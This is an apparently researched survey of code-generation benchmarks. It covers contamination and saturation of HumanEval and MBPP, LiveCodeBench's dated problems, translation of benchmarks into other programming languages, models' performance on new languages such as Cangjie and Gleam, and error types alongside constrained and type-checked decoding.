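| The two strongest in Kadam's test | | About 96% | | |
| The four base models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* | 76.4–100% | 70.7–84.8% | 72.2–92.6% | 68.8–81.8% |
| Five small base models in the Mellum 2 report | 41.5–57.3% | 37.2–51.2% | 50.6–67.0% | 52.9–64.5% |

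The last row comes from the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), in which JetBrains compares its own small model with four others. Some of these models score higher on MBPP+ than on MBPP, which is possible because the two use different sets of problems.

Kadam describes HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as "legacy anchors" for leading models, useful mainly for comparison with earlier work. At the leading model launches of 2026, the coding benchmarks developers reported most often were Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, which has agents carry out long tasks in real software projects. The older SWE-bench Verified is also nearly saturated, with a top score of 97% in September 2026.

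The older benchmarks remain common in research on small models, base models and training methods. *No Second Run* (2026) uses HumanEval and EvalPlus to evaluate a base model with 30 billion parameters. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses HumanEval, MBPP and their EvalPlus versions to compare models after different kinds of training. The problems are short, take little compute to run and are still hard enough to separate such models. Contamination is a bigger worry than saturation for these models, since a base model that has memorized nearly all of HumanEval can score 100% on it.

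Selection can also happen when results are reported. In *No Second Run*, the scores of one competing model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, depended heavily on the prompt, so the researchers tried several configurations and reported the best result on each benchmark. This favors the competitor but makes its scores hard to compare with those of models tested under a single configuration.

Researchers can also drop problems that a model already solves every time. The model in *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026) solved 223 of the 378 MBPP+ problems in all 16 attempts. A new method had little room to improve on those, so the paper reports results for the other 155, where the model averaged 39.6%. This makes improvements easier to see, but the scores are not comparable with ordinary MBPP+ scores. The model's initial score on the 155 problems is also slightly too low, because selecting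 problems it failed at least once favors those on which it happened to be unlucky.

Kadam's experiments show how a benchmark can mislead when models score near its maximum. He tested ten techniques for making code cleaner, faster or more secure. On the two strongest models, almost all of them lowered the HumanEval+ score, by up to 9.94 points. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training data ended, none made a clear difference to correctness.

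One explanation is that the models had memorized HumanEval+ answers and the techniques led them away from those answers. Another is that a model scoring 96% has much more room to fall than to rise. Kadam notes that the results fit both explanations. The contest scores also had wider margins of error, so a small loss there would have been harder to detect.

### Measuring saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close together for it to rank them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a measure that they calculated for 60 benchmarks. They take the scores of the top five models, written as fractions from s₁ (best) to s₅, and divide the gap between first and fifth by its estimated standard error:

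R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if all five models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. On LiveCodeBench, the gap was 3.9 points and the standard error 7.6, so the ratio R was 0.51 and the index 0.77.

A standard error of 7.6 points is surprisingly large for a benchmark with about 1,000 problems. The reason is that the formula uses the square root of the number of problems, n, in place of n itself:

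SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n )

LiveCodeBench therefore counts as if it had only about 32 problems. Akhtar and colleagues chose this because benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions have tiny standard errors, which would otherwise have dominated the comparison.

The choice can change a benchmark's category. If the best model scores 96% on HumanEval and the fifth-best scores 91%, this formula gives an index of 0.77, which counts as high. With the actual number of problems, 164, the index would be 0.03, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the actual numbers, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% remained in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

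A high index also doesn't mean that models have mastered the task, because it measures only how closely the top scores cluster. Akhtar and colleagues use "saturation" only for benchmarks where those scores are also near the ceiling, and "stagnation" where they merely cluster. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Akhtar and colleagues also tested which design choices went with slower saturation:

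- **Private test questions** made no measurable difference, but only four of the benchmarks had them.
- **Free-form answers** were no better than multiple choice.
- **Varied wording**, as opposed to questions built from templates, did not help significantly.
- **Several languages** seemed to help, but mainly because the multilingual benchmarks were newer.
- **Questions written by experts** did go with lower saturation at similar ages. The expert-written benchmarks were also newer overall, so this is not certain.

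Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, and HumanEval is both old and small. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated, since a larger n lowers the standard error and therefore the index.

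### LiveCodeBench and problems with dates

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses contamination by recording when each problem first appeared. It uses programs to collect problems and their contest dates from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. A model whose training data ends in November 2023 cannot have seen a problem from a January 2024 contest, so its score on problems published after that cutoff is free of this kind of contamination. A sudden fall in score at the cutoff suggests that the earlier problems had leaked.

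They found several such falls in models from 2023 and 2024. A 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September 2023, the month of its release. Each two-month period had only about 40 LeetCode problems, but chance can't explain a fall of that size. The score of Mistral's Codestral fell from 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones.

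The scores fell mainly on LeetCode problems and stayed fairly steady on AtCoder problems. LeetCode solutions may have been more common in the training data, or the later LeetCode problems may have been harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) checks for the second possibility with control models trained after the last problem appeared. These models could have seen every problem, so if their scores fall at the same date, the problems probably became harder. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, a gap of 5.1 points remained, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to 11.5. The gap was also clearest in April and May 2024, before the model's July cutoff. The paper therefore does not claim to have detected leakage at the cutoff.

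Jain and colleagues also compared scores on the easy LiveCodeBench problems with scores on HumanEval+. Base models and closed commercial models did about equally well on both, but many open models with further training did much better on HumanEval+ than on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. For example, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters solved 60% of HumanEval+ and 26% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems. On HumanEval+, it ranked above Command R+, which is nearly 100 times larger. The gap is more likely to come from the later training than from HumanEval+ being easier, because the base models don't show a similar gap. This fits what Matton and colleagues found with synthetic data.

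The method works only as long as new problems keep coming. According to Kadam, the latest release of LiveCodeBench, version 6, has 1,055 problems, the last of them from April 2025. A model whose training data extends into 2026 could have seen them all. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) divides the problems at August 2024 to compare older ones with newer ones, but the training data of one of its models, OLMo 3, extends past both halves, so that model could have seen the newer problems too.

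The last public update of LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder relative of LiveCodeBench with problems from Codeforces and international olympiads, covered July to September 2025. Kadam therefore had to apply its method to later contests to test current models on problems they could not have seen. In the data that Akhtar and colleagues used, the top five models on LiveCodeBench itself were only 3.9 points apart, so using problems with known release dates had not prevented the scores from bunching.

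### BigCodeBench and tasks that use libraries

Contest problems are harder than HumanEval's, but a self-contained program can still solve most of them. Programmers more often combine ready-made functions from existing libraries. BigCodeBench, released in 2024, has 1,140 Python tasks that draw on 139 libraries. A task might require a function that reads a table of daily temperatures, calculates monthly averages with the pandas library and draws a labelled chart with the Matplotlib library.

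To solve the task, a model has to choose the right library functions, give them the inputs they need and correctly handle what they return. It also has to follow several instructions at once. A program that calculates every average correctly still fails if it omits a chart label that a test checks for. The tests may therefore have to inspect a table, a file or a chart instead of a single number or string.

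In 2024, the best models solved about 60% of BigCodeBench's tasks. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) used BigCodeBench alongside HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to study four code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their HumanEval+ scores ranged from 34.1% to 78.0%, so the older benchmark still separated models of this size. BigCodeBench covers a broader range of tasks, but unlike LiveCodeBench, it has no dated releases. Its tasks have been public since 2024 and can leak into training data in the same ways as HumanEval's.

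## Translating the benchmarks into other programming languages

HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench all test Python, so a high score is little direct evidence of how well a model writes Java or Rust. Writing new problems for every language takes a lot of work, so most researchers have translated existing ones instead. This is easier than translating programs in general, because the model writes the solution and only the prompt and the tests need translating.

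### How MultiPL-E translates a problem

In *MultiPL-E*, Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022) translated HumanEval and MBPP into 18 languages. They wrote a small compiler for each language, ranging from 38 lines of code for Racket to 479 for Swift. Each compiler converts the signature, the tests, the types if the language needs them, and Python terms in the description, but not the reference solution.

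HumanEval problem 136, `largest_smallest_integers`, shows what this involves. The function takes a list of whole numbers and returns a pair, the largest negative number and the smallest positive one, with `None` for either if the list has no such number. Two of its 12 tests are:

```python
assert largest_smallest_integers([2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]) == (None, 1)
assert largest_smallest_integers([1, 3, 4, 5, 6, -2]) == (-2, 1)
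```

In Rust, whose compiler checks types before a program can run, the problem looks roughly like this:

```rust
/// (description of the task)
/// >>> largest_smallest_integers(vec![2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7])
/// (None, Some(1))
fn largest_smallest_integers(lst: Vec<isize>) -> (Option<isize>, Option<isize>) {
    // the model writes this part
}

fn main() {
    assert_eq!(largest_smallest_integers(vec![2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]), (None, Some(1)));
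    assert_eq!(largest_smallest_integers(vec![1, 3, 4, 5, 6, -2]), (Some(-2), Some(1)));
}
```

The compiler first needs the types. Type annotations are optional in Python, and the original signature of this problem has none. Cassano and colleagues added annotations to the few HumanEval problems that lacked them. MBPP has no annotations, so they inferred the types from the values in the asserts.

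The types then determine how to translate each value. Rust represents a number that may be missing as an `Option`, which is either `None` or the number wrapped in `Some`. The Python number 1 therefore stays `1` inside the list but becomes `Some(1)` in the result. A compiler that ignored the types would produce a test that Rust rejects, and every solution would fail.

The last step is to choose an equality check. Python's `==` and Rust's `assert_eq!` compare lists and pairs item by item. In JavaScript, the usual `===` only checks whether two arrays are the same object in memory, so it would fail every correct program that returns a new array. The JavaScript tests use a comparison function from a testing library instead.

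The wording of the description also changes. "List" becomes "vector" in Rust and "array" in JavaScript. Perl traditionally has no true-or-false type, so `True` and `False` in a docstring become `1` and an empty string in the Perl version. The examples keep Python's `>>>` marker in every language because many languages have no equivalent.

Even when perfectly translated, a problem can be harder in one language than in another. Cassano and colleagues show a Python program by Codex that replaces an empty list with `None` and then crashes when it tries to compute the maximum of `None`. Rust's standard function for the maximum of a sequence returns `None` if the sequence is empty, as this problem requires.

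### What the compilers cannot translate

The method works for tests whose inputs and outputs are plain data, such as numbers, strings and lists, but not for tests that take or return functions. Almost all HumanEval and MBPP tests use plain data, so Cassano and colleagues lost few problems. They dropped three HumanEval problems with a helper function in the prompt, such as `decode_cyclic`, because a compiler would have had to translate the helper's body. They replaced random tests with fixed ones in two others. Up to five more problems are missing in some typed languages because those problems use types such as Python's `Any`, which accepts any value.

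They left out C and SQL because neither has natural counterparts for the Python data types in the benchmarks. For example, a C array does not record its own length, and C's standard library has no dictionary. SQL queries work on tables, so a problem that takes a list and returns a pair would have to be rewritten as a different problem.

MBPP needed a larger change. Cassano and colleagues removed the asserts from its prompts and added a signature to each, so MultiPL-E's MBPP scores are not comparable with scores in the original format. The asserts were also the only examples in the prompts. Without them, the signature for `smallest_missing` shows three inputs but not what the last two are for.

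### Codex in 19 languages

The 2022 scores are out of date, but they were the first for many of these languages. Cassano and colleagues tested three models, and the strongest was a newer version of Codex. On HumanEval, it solved 45.9% of the Python problems with one sample each and 2.3 percentage points more in JavaScript, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.43). Its scores in C++, Scala and TypeScript were also not reliably different from its Python score. On MBPP, however, Codex did best in Python, with 60.3%, and its scores in all the other languages were significantly lower.

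Cassano and colleagues took the HumanEval result as a sign that leaked Python solutions had hardly raised Codex's score, since the JavaScript versions were new. This argument is weak because a model that remembers how to solve a problem in Python can reuse the method in JavaScript. Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues (2023) found in *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* that hard problems can become much easier when the prompt includes a solution in another language, and a memorized solution could help in the same way.

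A language's popularity predicted the models' scores only imperfectly. All three models did best on the most widely used languages. But Lua, with 0.2% of the activity on GitHub, was Codex's ninth-best language, and Codex solved more than 40% of the HumanEval problems in it. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts existing code, predicted the scores no better. In an earlier study, Codex had its highest perplexity on JavaScript and TypeScript, two of its best languages here, though that study probably used an older version of the model.

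Scores were about the same overall for languages with and without type annotations. Types could have helped by narrowing down what a program can do, or hurt by giving the model more to get right. Cassano and colleagues tested the effect of types more directly in Python and TypeScript. Removing the annotations from the Python prompts made no significant difference, but replacing every type in the TypeScript signatures with "any" lowered the score by 2.5 points. They suggest that precise types help in TypeScript because good TypeScript code normally has them, so a prompt without them is unlike the code the model learned from.

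### How translation choices move the score

Writing a compiler involves many small decisions, and some of them affected the results. Perl functions traditionally have no named inputs and receive a single array of values. The Perl compiler adds lines to the prompt that take the values out of the array and name them. Without those lines, Codex's HumanEval score in Perl fell by 8 percentage points.

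Comment style also affected the scores. Changing the description from single-line comments to one multi-line comment raised the score in Racket by 1.9 points and lowered it in PHP by 3.1. Both effects were statistically significant, and their directions could not have been predicted from the rules of the languages.

Removing the examples from the prompt clearly lowered the scores, but leaving them in Python syntax instead of translating them made no significant difference. Translating terms such as "list" had a small but reliable effect. A different comment style could produce differences as large as the two or three points that separate some languages, including Codex's lead in JavaScript.

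### Compilers, hand translation and new problems

Athiwaratkun and colleagues at Amazon built a similar set of compilers at about the same time. Their version of MBPP, called MBXP, covers 12 languages besides Python. It also infers types from the tests, and if an input is sometimes a whole number and sometimes a decimal, it chooses the more general type. Since the compilers do not translate solutions, the team had a model write solutions in the new languages and kept those that passed the tests. (They also translated HumanEval and called the result HumanEvalX, which is easily confused with HumanEval-X, a different benchmark.)

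Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *CodeGeeX*, made HumanEval-X by rewriting all 164 problems by hand in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go, including the reference solutions. This let them adapt the tests to each language, and they changed the expected values where a language's conventions differ from Python's. For example, Python's `round` turns 2.5 into 2, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, but Java's `Math.round` gives 3. Python's function for writing a number in binary also puts `0b` in front of the digits, and Java's does not. If a compiler translates the tests by copying Python's values, a Java program that does what a Java programmer would expect can fail them.

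A third approach is to write separate problems for each language. For *McEval*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024) recruited ten software developers to write roughly 50 problems for each of 40 languages, with solutions and tests. They argue that translating everything from Python makes the problems less diverse.

| Benchmark | How the problems were made | Languages, including Python | Same problems in each language? | Source of the new solutions |
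|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPL-E | Compilers | 19 | Almost | None |
| MBXP | Compilers | 13 | Almost | A language model |
| HumanEval-X | Translation by hand | 5 | Yes | People |
| McEval | Written for each language | 40 | No | People |

McEval's scores are hard to compare between languages, since a model may do worse in Haskell than in Go just because the Haskell problems are harder. The scores are also imprecise. With 50 problems, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Translated benchmarks avoid the first difficulty because their problems match across languages, which also allows paired comparisons.

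HumanEval-X also shows that a model's success on a problem varies between languages. Zheng and colleagues gave their own model, CodeGeeX, 100 tries per problem. It solved 60.9% of the problems when all the tries were in its best language, and 63.0% when they were spread over five languages. This small gain means some problems were easier for the model in a language other than its best one.

### What gets copied, and what never gets tested

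Compilers that translate a benchmark's prompts also copy their faults. MultiPL-E's prompts preserve spelling mistakes from HumanEval and MBPP, such as "fnd" for "find", which are probably harmless. The wrong example in HumanEval's `median` prompt is worse, since a compiler that translates values without checking them reproduces it in every language. MultiPL-E leaves out HumanEval's faulty reference solutions, so those errors do not carry over.

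EvalPlus covers only Python, so translated versions of HumanEval normally keep its weak tests too, with only a handful per problem. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) translates EvalPlus's tests into C++, Java and JavaScript. In most other languages, a program that passes by luck, as ChatGPT's solution to problem 58 did, could still count as correct.

Translation can also add errors, which are more likely to survive in languages that few reviewers know. *SwiftEval* (2025) found that only 4 of 27 benchmarks included Swift, the main language for iPhone apps, and always as a translation from another language. It judged one of these, HumanEval-XL, unsuitable for measuring Swift code. A faulty translation rule can make a test impossible to pass. For example, a Java test printed by Athiwaratkun and colleagues calls a method on a plain whole number, which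 Java does not allow, so the test could never compile. Models did pass the Java tests, however, so the mistake is probably only in the printed example.

A more basic limitation is that Python problems do not test what is distinctive about another language. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives Rust's ownership rules as an example. These rules determine which part of a program may use or change a piece of data, and are much of what makes Rust hard to learn. A HumanEval function receives a list, computes a result and returns it, so the rules rarely cause trouble. A model could score well on the Rust version and still struggle with a typical Rust project.

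McEval was meant to avoid this, but most of its hard problems seem to test general programming, much as HumanEval's do. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) collected all 385 hard problems, then removed 35 that had no tests and 87 duplicates that appeared in more than one language. Of the remaining 263, they dropped only 36 as too specific to one language and translated the other 227 into nine languages.

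Compilers remain popular because they take little work to extend. *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (2026) uses MultiPL-E's rules, which now cover 25 languages, to test translation between programming languages.

### LiveCodeBench in twelve languages

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the translation. In its version of LiveCodeBench, the model writes a complete program that reads its input and prints its answer as text. Problems from AtCoder and Codeforces already work this way. LeetCode problems ask for a function, so a converter rewrites their inputs and outputs as text. For example, the table `[[1,2,3],[4,5,6]]` becomes the three lines `2` (the number of rows), `1 2 3` and `4 5 6`.

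The same tests then work in any language, with no need to translate types or choose an equality check. But the program has to read its input correctly, which takes more code in some languages than in others, and a model can fail at this even if its algorithm is right.

Ivanova and colleagues tested 24 open models on problems published between February and May 2025, running each model ten times. These are the average shares of problems solved by five of them:

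| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0% | 75.8% | 73.9% | 56.7% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 69.9% | 70.5% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 68.0% | 67.8% | 55.0% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 44.2% | 40.8% | 11.5% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 27.5% | 26.9% | 30.5% | 23.9% | 24.7% | 24.5% |

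OpenReasoning-Nemotron is only two points behind DeepSeek-R1 in Python, but DeepSeek-R1 solves more than twenty times as many problems in Rust. Ivanova and colleagues link the gap in Rust to training that did not explicitly cover several languages. The two best models also change order, with Qwen3 slightly ahead in Python and GPT-OSS far ahead in Rust and Go. A developer who uses Python scores to choose a model for Rust could easily pick the wrong one.

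The paper also concludes that models consistently do best in Python, which is true on average but not for the strongest models. The top three all scored slightly higher in C++ than in Python, though the differences are no larger than the usual variation between runs. Jiang and colleagues write that the abilities of leading models "degrade precipitously" in languages including C++ and Rust. In these results, the leading models show no such drop in C++, and whether they show one in Rust depends on the model.

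At least one low score probably reflects the format. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 28.8% of the problems in TypeScript but only 6.3% in JavaScript. TypeScript is essentially JavaScript with types added, so a model that can solve a problem in one should usually solve it in the other. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may come from reading the input or formatting the output. They tested no closed models, so their results don't show whether the leading commercial models have similar gaps.

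### Languages that models have barely seen

All twelve of those languages are common in training data. Testing a model on a language it was not trained on shows how much it can learn from its prompt. Athiwaratkun and colleagues had already found that including three solved problems in the prompt helped most in such languages. Without those examples, a model given a Ruby signature, which can look much like a Python one, sometimes continued in Python.

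*Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests six large models on Cangjie, a language released in 2024 for apps on Huawei's HarmonyOS. Its benchmark, CangjieBench, has 248 tasks translated by hand, made up of all 164 HumanEval problems and 84 tasks from ClassEval, which asks for a whole class (a group of related functions that share data) instead of a single function.

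They compared several kinds of help. The simplest was a summary of Cangjie's syntax, 2,146 tokens long, placed in every prompt. Another was retrieval, in which a search program picks passages from the official documentation, or pieces of existing Cangjie code, and adds them to the prompt. Finally, they let the models work as agents that could read the documentation, run the compiler and revise their code. The results for GPT-5, with one attempt per task, were:

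| Help given | HumanEval tasks solved | ClassEval tasks solved | All tasks solved | All tasks where the code compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 1.2% | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| Retrieved documentation | 36.0% | 7.1% | 26.2% | 29.8% |
| Retrieved code | 47.0% | 8.3% | 33.9% | 37.1% |
| Syntax summary | 64.0% | 23.8% | 50.4% | 58.1% |
| Agent | 84.8% | 32.1% | 66.9% | 80.6% |

Among programs written without help, nearly all that compiled also passed their tests. GPT-5's main difficulty was therefore writing valid Cangjie, rather than solving the problems. The models often used the syntax of other languages. For example, they wrote `if x > 0:` as in Python, but Cangjie requires brackets around the condition.

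With the summary, failures caused by foreign syntax fell from about 1,190 to about 280 across the six models. Failures caused by calling library functions that don't exist, or calling real ones wrongly, rose from about 175 to about 330. Cheng and colleagues recorded only the first fault in each program, so syntax errors had probably hidden some of these library errors before. The summary covers basic syntax such as loops but can't list everything in the standard library.

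GPT-5 did even better with ten samples per task and the summary in the prompt, with at least one sample correct on 96.3% of the HumanEval tasks. A description shorter than many news articles was enough for it to solve almost all of them, though not reliably. The agent solved 84.8% and used more than eight times as many tokens, but this comparison favours the ten samples because a task counts as solved if any of them passes the hidden tests.

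Adding a correct Python solution to the syntax summary lowered GPT-5's score on the HumanEval tasks from 64.0% to 44.5%, and the share of programs that compiled fell by about as much. The Python code seems to have led the model to use Python syntax. The agent scored higher with the Python solution, probably because it could correct such mistakes after running the compiler.

HumanEval is a favourable test of a summary because its problems need only a small part of a language. The score with the summary was much lower on the ClassEval tasks. Cheng and colleagues had to drop 16 ClassEval tasks that relied on Python libraries with no Cangjie counterpart, so the translated benchmark uses libraries less than real programming does.

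Giagnorio and colleagues studied two other new languages, Gleam and MoonBit. They translated HumanEval, MBPP and the 227 hard McEval problems into both, and ran the same problems in seven established languages. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, an older model whose training data ends in 2023:

| Language | Public GitHub repositories (July 2025) | HumanEval | Hard McEval problems |
|---|---|---|---|
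| Python | 21,500,000 | 91% | 78% |
| R | 981,000 | 64% | 55% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 82% | 65% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 60% | 32% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 8% | 1% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 13% | 1% |

Lua again did better than its popularity would predict. It scored higher than R in 11 of 12 comparisons across four models and three benchmarks, perhaps because it resembles Python more than R does. Similarity to other languages may also explain why the scores in Gleam and MoonBit were not zero. For example, the MoonBit solution to an MBPP problem about the volume of a cube, `return l * l * l;`, is the same in many languages.

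Examples in the prompt helped, but by very different amounts. With five similar functions added to the prompt, o3-mini's HumanEval score in MoonBit rose from 7% to 39%. GPT-4o's score in Gleam rose only from 8% to 15%, and on the hard problems only from 1.0% to 1.2%. Overall, retrieved documentation helped slightly less than examples. Documentation was also the weakest kind of help for GPT-5 in Cangjie. Nobody tried a syntax summary on Gleam or MoonBit, and the two studies used different models, so we can't tell whether a summary would have worked better there than examples.

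Further training improved results more than any prompt did. Giagnorio and colleagues trained a base model, Qwen 2.5 Coder with 32 billion parameters, on the little Gleam code and documentation they could find, about 28 million tokens. It then solved 33% of HumanEval in Gleam. To make it follow instructions as well, they subtracted the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the original base model from those of its published instruction-following version, and added the difference to their model. This raised the HumanEval score to 56% and the score on the hard problems from 12% to 26%.

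Newer models have probably seen more of these languages. GitHub had 560 Gleam repositories before March 2024, a fifth of the number in July 2025. As a language spreads, a low score on a benchmark like this becomes out of date, and the benchmark increasingly measures what a model already knows rather than what it can learn from the prompt.

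## Syntax errors, type errors and wrong behaviour

A program that Python cannot parse and a program that returns one wrong number each count as one failed sample. To find out what a model gets wrong, researchers have to sort the failures into syntax errors, type errors, other runtime errors and wrong behaviour.

### Where generated programs fail

Austin and colleagues classified model failures on MBPP in 2021, testing models with 244 million to 137 billion parameters. Even the smallest models wrote syntactically valid Python about 80% of the time, although most samples from the smallest one had a syntax or type error. Syntax errors and crashes became much rarer as the models grew. In over 63% of the largest model's failures, the program ran but failed an assert because it returned a wrong value.

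Some of those programs solved a more common problem than the one in the prompt. One task was to find the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, but the model wrote a program that returned the largest digit. A compiler cannot catch this kind of error because the program is valid code that solves a different problem.

Cassano and colleagues made a finer breakdown for Codex's HumanEval programs in four languages, with about 32,000 programs in each. These shares are calculated from their error counts:

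| Kind of error | Python | C# | Swift | Racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | 65% | 71% | 46% | 35% |
| Crash or timeout | 19% | 21% | 5% | 6% |
| Undefined name or similar fault | 11% | 6% | 34% | 24% |
| Type error | Under 1% | 1% | 12% | 17% |
| Misuse of a feature particular to the language | 1% | Under 1% | 2% | 8% |
| Error that human programmers rarely make | 2% | 1% | Under 1% | 9% |

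The comparison between languages is rough because some programs produced several errors and count more than once, and some languages give more specific error messages than others. But wrong results were the largest group in all four languages, and they made up a smaller share in Swift and Racket, which are less common in training data than Python.

Undefined names were the most common fault in the third row for every language. One Python program used `Counter` without importing it, a C# program called an undefined `IsPrime` function, and a Racket program used `return`, which is not a Racket keyword. The last row includes 253 Python errors from programs that explicitly raised a "not implemented" error, as an unfinished template would. Codex also began writing web pages or Markdown (a text-formatting syntax) in over 600 Racket outputs, perhaps because Racket files start with `#lang racket`,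 which looks like a Markdown heading.

Some newer models still make simple mistakes like these. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) examines 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. Seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-oss-120B, wrote them for contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. Undeclared variables, missing imports and simple type mismatches were frequent. Of the 52,669 programs that did not compile, 23,416 were in Rust and only 6,996 in Java. The models attempted the same problems in each language, but a failed program could lead to further attempts, which may have widened the gap. The study left out programs that ran but gave wrong results, so its counts can't show what share of all failures these errors made up.

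A program that fails a type check may also have other faults. TypeScript programs can run even if they fail the check, so Cassano and colleagues ran Codex's programs without the check. The pass rate did not change significantly (p = 0.14), which suggests that most of the programs that the check had rejected would have failed their tests anyway.

### Blocking tokens that break the grammar

Constrained decoding prevents invalid code by checking each token before it becomes part of the output. Suppose a model writing a leap-year function in TypeScript has produced `return (year % 4 === 0`. The next step might go like this:

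1. The model gives a 60% probability to `;`, 30% to `)` and 10% to `&&`.
2. The decoding software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, say `;`.
3. A checker tests whether the text so far, with this token added, could still be the start of a valid program. It could not, because a statement can't end inside an open bracket.
4. The software sets the probability of `;` to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 100%, which gives `)` 75% and `&&` 25%. It then picks again.
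5. Once a token passes the check, the software adds it to the output and the model predicts the next one. The model can end its output only when the program is complete.

Let L be the set of all valid programs. The checker accepts a partial program s if there is some text s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L. An ordinary compiler can't do this because it checks finished programs and would reject almost every unfinished one. If every accepted text can be completed, the finished program must be valid, but the output may be invalid if the model runs out of tokens or time before it finishes.

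To check code against a grammar, the checker has to keep track of which brackets and blocks are still open, which a simple state machine with a stack can do. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) explain that this is complicated in practice because tokens don't line up with the units of a grammar. A single token such as `({` can cover the end of one unit and the start of the next, so the checker must be able to match part of a token.

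Grammars of this kind also can't track which variables a program has declared or what types they have, information that a type checker needs.

### Adding types to the check

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built such a checker for a large part of TypeScript. They illustrate it with an unfinished solution to an MBPP problem:

```typescript
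function is_int(text: string): boolean {
    const num = Number(text);
    return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function `parseInt` needs a string as its first input, but `num` is a number. Here are five ways the code could continue:

| Next text | Grammar check | Type check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Blocked | Blocked | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | Allowed | Blocked | This makes the name `number`, which the program has not declared |
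| `()` | Allowed | Blocked | A number can't be called like a function |
| `, 10)` | Allowed | Blocked | This passes a number where `parseInt` needs a string |
| `.toString()` | Allowed | Allowed | This turns the number into a string |

CodeLlama 34B, an open model, wrote the fourth continuation when nothing constrained it. With the type check, it wrote the fifth.

The checker can't reject `num` just for having the wrong type, because later text may change the expression's type. It therefore searches for a chain of operations that leads from the current type to the required one. Here, `.toString` gives a function, and calling it returns a string, so a valid continuation exists.

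The check rarely rejects a token. When Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in the study, wrote HumanEval solutions, its first pick was valid for 99.4% of tokens. The check still increased the median time to write a solution, on average across the models, by 39.1% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP.

### Constraining only the programs that failed

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on MultiPL-E's TypeScript versions of the two benchmarks. They drew four samples for each of 159 HumanEval problems and one for each of 384 MBPP problems. For comparison, they calculated how many compiler errors would disappear if a perfect grammar check removed every syntax error:

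| Reduction in compiler errors | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect grammar check (calculated) | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Type check (measured) | 74.8% | 56.0% |

(Averaging the paper's per-model type-check results gives slightly different figures, 75.3% and 52.1%.) Most TypeScript compiler errors are type errors, so a grammar check alone can't remove many of them.

Pass rates rose much less. These are the HumanEval results for three of the models, out of 636 samples each. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures:

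| Model | Did not compile, without and with the type check | Pass rate, without and with the type check | Newly compiling programs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 → 44 | 29.1% → 30.2% | 7 of 59 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 → 28 | 41.0% → 43.4% | 15 of 58 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 → 2 | 79.6% → 81.8% | 14 of 15 |

The gain in pass rate is the share of samples that did not compile, multiplied by the share of those that compiled with the constraints, multiplied by the share of those that then passed. For Gemma 2 2B, this is 16.2% × 57% × 12%, or 1.1 percentage points. For Qwen2.5 32B, it is 2.7% × 88% × 93%, or 2.2 points.

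Gemma made many compiler errors, but its gain was small because most of its repaired programs were still wrong. Qwen also gained little because it had few errors to repair, though nearly all of its repaired programs were correct. About 35% of the Gemma programs that compiled from the start were correct, compared with a far smaller share of its repaired programs. One likely reason is that Gemma made more type errors on problems that were hard for it.

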